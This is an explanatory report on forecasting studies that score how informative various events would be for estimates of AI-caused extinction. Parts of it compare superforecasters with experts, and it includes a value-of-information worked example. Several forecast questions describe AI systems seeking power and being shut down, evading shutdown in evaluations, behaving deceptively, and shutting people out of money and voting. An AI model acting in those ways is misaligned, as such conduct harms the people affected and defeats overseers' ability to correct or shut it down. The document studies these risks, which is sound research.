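The value of information (VOI) of a question depends on how far each possible answer would move a forecaster's risk estimate. Write *U* for extinction, *c* for a yes and ¬*c* for a no. McCaslin and colleagues measure the distance from an old probability *p* to a new one *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

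D(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

VOI is the average distance, weighted by the probability of each answer:

VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U*|*c*) ‖ P(*U*)) + P(¬*c*) × D(P(*U*|¬*c*) ‖ P(*U*)).

The forecaster doesn't need to state the risk after a no, because the two possible risks must average out to the current one:

P(*U*) = P(*c*)P(*U*|*c*) + P(¬*c*)P(*U*|¬*c*).

The most valuable thing a forecaster could learn is whether *U* itself will happen. Learning this has a VOI of −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the entropy of *U*, where *p* = P(*U*). POM VOI is a question's VOI as a percentage of this maximum. Using a percentage makes it easier to compare sceptics with worried people, because the maximum is about 0.017 for someone who puts the risk at 0.25% and about 0.45 for someone who puts it at 16.8%.

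Suppose a forecaster currently puts the risk at 2%. The table gives scores for two hypothetical indicators for this forecaster: a hardware measure that is equally likely to come out high or low, and a warning incident that probably won't happen.

| | Hardware measure | Warning incident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 50% | 10% |
| Risk after a yes | 2.2% | 8% |
| Risk after a no | 1.8% | 1.33% |
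| Distance after a yes | 0.00010 | 0.0528 |
| Distance after a no | 0.00011 | 0.0013 |
| VOI | 0.00010 | 0.0064 |
| Highest possible VOI | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| POM VOI | 0.10% | 6.6% |

On average, the incident shifts the risk estimate by 1.2 percentage points and the hardware measure shifts it by 0.2, a sixfold difference. The incident scores 63 times as high, though, because the Kullback–Leibler distance grows roughly with the square of a small shift. Squared error, used earlier to define added information, would make the incident 100 times as informative. By either measure, an indicator that always shifts the estimate slightly scores far below one that occasionally shifts it a lot.

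One superforecaster put the risk at 0.1%, gave an event a 0.5% chance and would have raised that estimate of the risk to 10% if the event happened. For these numbers, the formula gives 25% of the maximum, the same score that McCaslin and colleagues report.

### What the two groups found informative

Many of the questions concern AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The table gives the average POM VOI of nine questions. A dash means the experts did not rate the question.

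| Event | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
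| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI outscores at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| The United States legally limits how much computing capacity people or firms may have | 2050 | 0.13% | – |

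The superforecasters gave their highest scores to concrete harm. The experts gave theirs to questions about whether anyone had solved alignment.

The two groups would move their risk estimates in opposite directions if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. The experts would raise theirs by a factor of 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there might be no AGI at all. The experts presumably worried more about AGI that exists but isn't aligned.

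The superforecasters gave a 53% chance that an AI would pass the exam by 2040, close to the experts' 60%. If one did, the superforecasters would barely change their average risk estimate, whereas the experts would raise theirs by a factor of 1.4. The superforecasters' low estimates of risk therefore don't come simply from doubting that AI will become capable.

Other capability milestones did no better with the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues also had them rate popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. One on whether AI would answer questions about a whole novel scored 0.05%, and one on whether robots would meet RoboCup's goal of competing with human footballers scored 0.02%. The scores for AI generating a full-length film and for a language model beating a top chess grandmaster both rounded to zero. An indicator can therefore be specific to AI and still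 be of almost no use to these forecasters in predicting extinction.

The interview-derived questions due by 2030 scored, on average, nine times as high as comparable popular questions (p = 0.025). That isn't surprising, as the interviews were meant to find informative questions and the sites were not. Still, many popular AI questions are about capabilities, and the comparison suggests that people choose them for reasons other than how informative they are about risk.

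Deep learning revenue is the best-rated measure of AI's commercial growth. Its score of 1.68% is higher than that of any capability milestone the superforecasters rated. The score may not mean much, though, because in an earlier round, when the same people spent about a minute on each question, everyone who answered gave the measure zero. The researchers don't explain the change.

The experts' 10.19% for high investment is the score for a question about the three years after the world's total spending on computing for machine learning first reaches $1 trillion. The question asks whether experts then think that alignment is hard and Congress is paying little attention. The spending mainly determines when the question applies, so the score doesn't show how much, if anything, experts would learn from the spending figure alone.

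McCaslin and colleagues suggest that if government officials who monitor AI mostly track capabilities and investment, they may be giving those signals too much weight as evidence about extinction. But they call the experts' ratings relatively weak evidence. The scores also leave out how early a signal arrives, which matters because a government would want to act before an informative event such as the deaths of a million people.

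### Computing questions that missed the main survey

None of the 15 questions in the study's main ratings table is a general IT indicator. The superforecasters separately rated a question about legal limits on computing capacity, but it concerns regulation rather than progress in computing. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about general IT indicators.

Some interviewees did suggest computing measures, and four of the 75 questions come fairly close.

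| Subject | What would count as a yes by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers | The combined speed of the ten fastest machines in the TOP500 rises more than 100-fold within a year |
| Nvidia's GPUs | Between 2027 and 2030, their speed at training a fixed model improves so slowly that it would take at least five years to double |
| Price of computing | Computing for the main AI models costs more than in the "low progress" version of Cotra's forecast |
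| IT's share of the economy | Software and information services exceed 15% of US GDP, and output in the US or the EU is more than 15% above any earlier year |

A fifth question, for 2050, combines the price of computing with a survey of AI researchers about safeguards. An interviewee also proposed asking whether the largest training run would match Cotra's forecast, but training compute is specific to AI.

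None of these questions passed the first filter, but forecasters may still have found them informative, because the filter did not keep every question that scored well. Among questions due by 2030, it kept the superforecasters' top question and two favourites of five "proxies", who knew the experts' views well and stood in for them. It also kept a question that divided the groups, one that both found fairly informative, a random one from the lower half of the rankings and a popular one from Metaculus. A computing question could therefore have ranked second among the superforecasters and still been left out of the main survey.

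The filter also predicted later ratings poorly. McCaslin and colleagues brought back two questions it had removed, and one of them, about mass deaths, got the superforecasters' highest score. For questions due by 2030, the correlation between a superforecaster's quick ratings and their later ones was 0.03. The study reports first-round scores only for questions that reached a later survey, so it doesn't show how the computing questions scored.

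The supercomputer question would probably have scored badly because it is so extreme. It requires a 100-fold rise within a year, whereas the combined speed of the TOP500 rose by 25% in the half-year to June 2026. If a forecaster gave such a jump a 1 in 1,000 chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 2% to 20% if it happened, the POM VOI would still be only 0.3%. A low score for this question would therefore be weak evidence about the value of following ordinary growth in the TOP500.

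The other three questions have different problems as tests of general indicators. The GPU and price questions are specifically about computing for AI, and the GDP question also requires explosive economic growth. A forecaster who raised their risk estimate after a yes on the GDP question might be responding only to the growth in output.

The interviewees' choice of topics is better evidence, because they could name almost any event and seldom named a computing trend. Fifteen of the 21 experts named something to do with alignment as one of the best warning signs, and ten named concrete harms. Of the 75 questions, 44 concern AI capabilities or investment in AI, while five, by a generous count, involve progress in general computing or the IT sector.

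The interview format probably contributed to this. Interviewers asked for events, and people tended to suggest dramatic ones. A steady fall in chip prices is hard to describe as an event. Forecasters may also already expect prices to keep falling, in which case they would learn little from confirming it.

The low ratings for capability milestones provide another indirect argument. Suppose hardware progress affects extinction risk only by changing what AI can do. A forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do would then learn nothing more about the risk from hardware figures. By the data-processing inequality, those figures can't carry more information about the risk than full knowledge of AI's capabilities would.

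If an AI passing a demanding exam would hardly change the superforecasters' forecasts, an ordinary report on chip prices is unlikely to change them much. But one exam is an incomplete measure of capability, so its 0.14% isn't a strict upper limit for chip prices. Hardware might also affect the risk in other ways, such as by determining how many groups can afford a dangerous model. The argument is weaker for the experts, who rated the exam at 4.19%.

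A hardware question with two equally likely answers would have to move a 2% risk forecast to about 2.8% or 1.2% to match the 1.68% for deep learning revenue. Someone who expects computing to be the main obstacle to dangerous AI might respond that strongly to news that chips had stopped improving, but participants in the study's main survey had no chance to report this.

### Why the rankings are fragile

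One superforecaster determined much of the group's ranking. That person gave the 25% score in the earlier example, for the question about AI shutting people out of money, voting and other parts of life. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, and three of them would not have changed their risk estimates at all. Without the 25% score, the question's average would have fallen from 3.55% to below those of several questions it ranked above.

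The same forecaster had given the question only 1.8% two months earlier. The forecaster gave the pathogen question 43% in that earlier round, but only 1.2% in the later one. Between the rounds, the researchers reworded the pathogen question but not the other question.

One forecaster's high rating also raised the average for the question about mass deaths. McCaslin and colleagues kept such ratings in the averages because one unusual person in a group of eight may represent a real faction. That's reasonable, but it means the averages describe the typical forecaster poorly. The pathogen question had broader support, and its highest individual rating was 5.2%.

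After correcting for multiple comparisons, no two individual questions had average scores that differed to a statistically significant degree in either group. For the superforecasters, every corrected p-value was 1. The data therefore don't show that the question about deep learning revenue is more informative than, for example, the one about a deceptive AI system, which scored 0.98%.

Comparisons between sets of questions are a little more reliable. The experts gave questions due between 2040 and 2070 an average of 5.9%, against 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = 0.043). They expected to learn much less from the next few years than from later decades, which suggests that early indicators of any kind will be less informative.

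Forecasters also find these judgements hard to make. Some initially gave contradictory answers, implying that the event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. They were asked to correct such answers, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate.

### What would narrow the disagreement

A question may be informative for both sceptics and worried people without bringing their forecasts closer together. If a warning incident doubled everyone's estimate, for example, estimates of 1% and 20% would become 2% and 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement expected to remain once they know the answer to a question.

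The Forecasting Research Institute applied this measure in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The eight superforecasters who rated the conditional-tree questions had all taken part, so they already knew the arguments well.

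Participants in this study forecast the risk of existential catastrophe, which included a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether ARC Evals, an AI evaluation organisation now called METR, would find in its tests that AI systems could operate autonomously in dangerous ways, including avoiding being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

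Some questions mattered more to individual participants. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The Institute gives two examples, both using an event with a 20% probability. A worried participant who gave the catastrophe a 25% chance would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who gave it a 1% chance would move to 3.37% if the event happened and 0.41% if it didn't. The POM VOI formula gives about 5% for the first example and 9.5% for the second.

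Both groups also thought that whether their own peers changed their minds would be highly informative. The Institute thinks participants mostly saw this as indirect evidence, because people they trusted would probably have a good reason for changing their minds. The drawback of this indicator is that somebody else must first work out what the evidence means.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after 2030. The groups differed on when AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. When the Institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the many species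 that humans have driven extinct. Chip prices might help to forecast the timing of AI progress, but they wouldn't settle the other disagreements.

The two studies also differ on whether warning incidents should raise or lower estimates of the risk. In the conditional-trees study, experts would raise their estimates by a factor of 1.9 on average if AI shut people out of important parts of life. In the other study, worried participants would lower theirs after a series of increasingly harmful incidents. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader that such incidents might prompt a useful response from society, but it also warned against reading much into ratings by four to six experts. Anyone who uses an incident count to forecast risk has to decide which effect is stronger.

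Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published a peer-reviewed account of the collaboration in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

### Expected and actual changes of mind

VOI is based on how people expect to react to news, but they may react differently when it comes. The best way to check would be to ask the same people again after a question resolves. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this from 2030, when the main questions start to resolve.

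Forecasts already seem to move for reasons the questions don't capture. In early 2024, seven of the eight superforecasters estimated the risk under every combination of four leading indicators. They would multiply their average estimate by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. But two of the seven had changed their unconditional estimates since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The remaining five had not changed theirs.

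Both changes were roughly fourfold, and they came years before any of the four indicators was due. For comparison, the group had expected rapid growth in deep learning revenue to raise the risk by an average factor of 2.5. McCaslin and colleagues say that events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the changes. If thinking alone can quadruple an estimate, small differences in VOI between questions mean very little.

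Six of the worried participants in the *Roots of Disagreement* study lowered their estimates during the project. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of them attributed this to the growing attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Someone who followed only computing or benchmarks would have expected the release of a more capable model to raise these forecasters' estimates.

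Larger groups can now forecast some of the same events. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the extinction question, four leading indicators and two forecasts of the risk for each indicator, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. The 2020 to 2023 tournament had no such conditional questions. These forecasts could show whether a larger group agrees with the study's ratings, but none of the four indicators is a computing measure.

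Early forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold differed from those in the study. In January 2025, 16 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined probability of 7.9% that AI would cause "administrative disempowerment", which covers AI shutting people out of important parts of life, before 2030. The study's superforecasters had averaged 16% and its experts 37%. A lightly traded Manifold market on whether an AI system would be shut down before 2050 for exhibiting power-seeking behaviour stood at 66% in May 2025, above the superforecasters' 38% and the experts' 54%.

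The power-seeking question could resolve long before 2050. It would resolve if an AI system that cost at least $5 million hacked something on its own and its developers then tried to disable it. The deception question could resolve even more easily, because a leading developer would only have to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, whether or not any damage followed. If it resolved because of a laboratory test, forecasters who had a damaging incident in mind might not raise their risk estimates at all.

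A new survey would therefore have to ask people about the event that actually happened, preferably just before and just after they heard about it. If the Institute waits until 2030 and compares the new estimates with those from 2023, the difference will reflect seven years of other news as well as the indicator.
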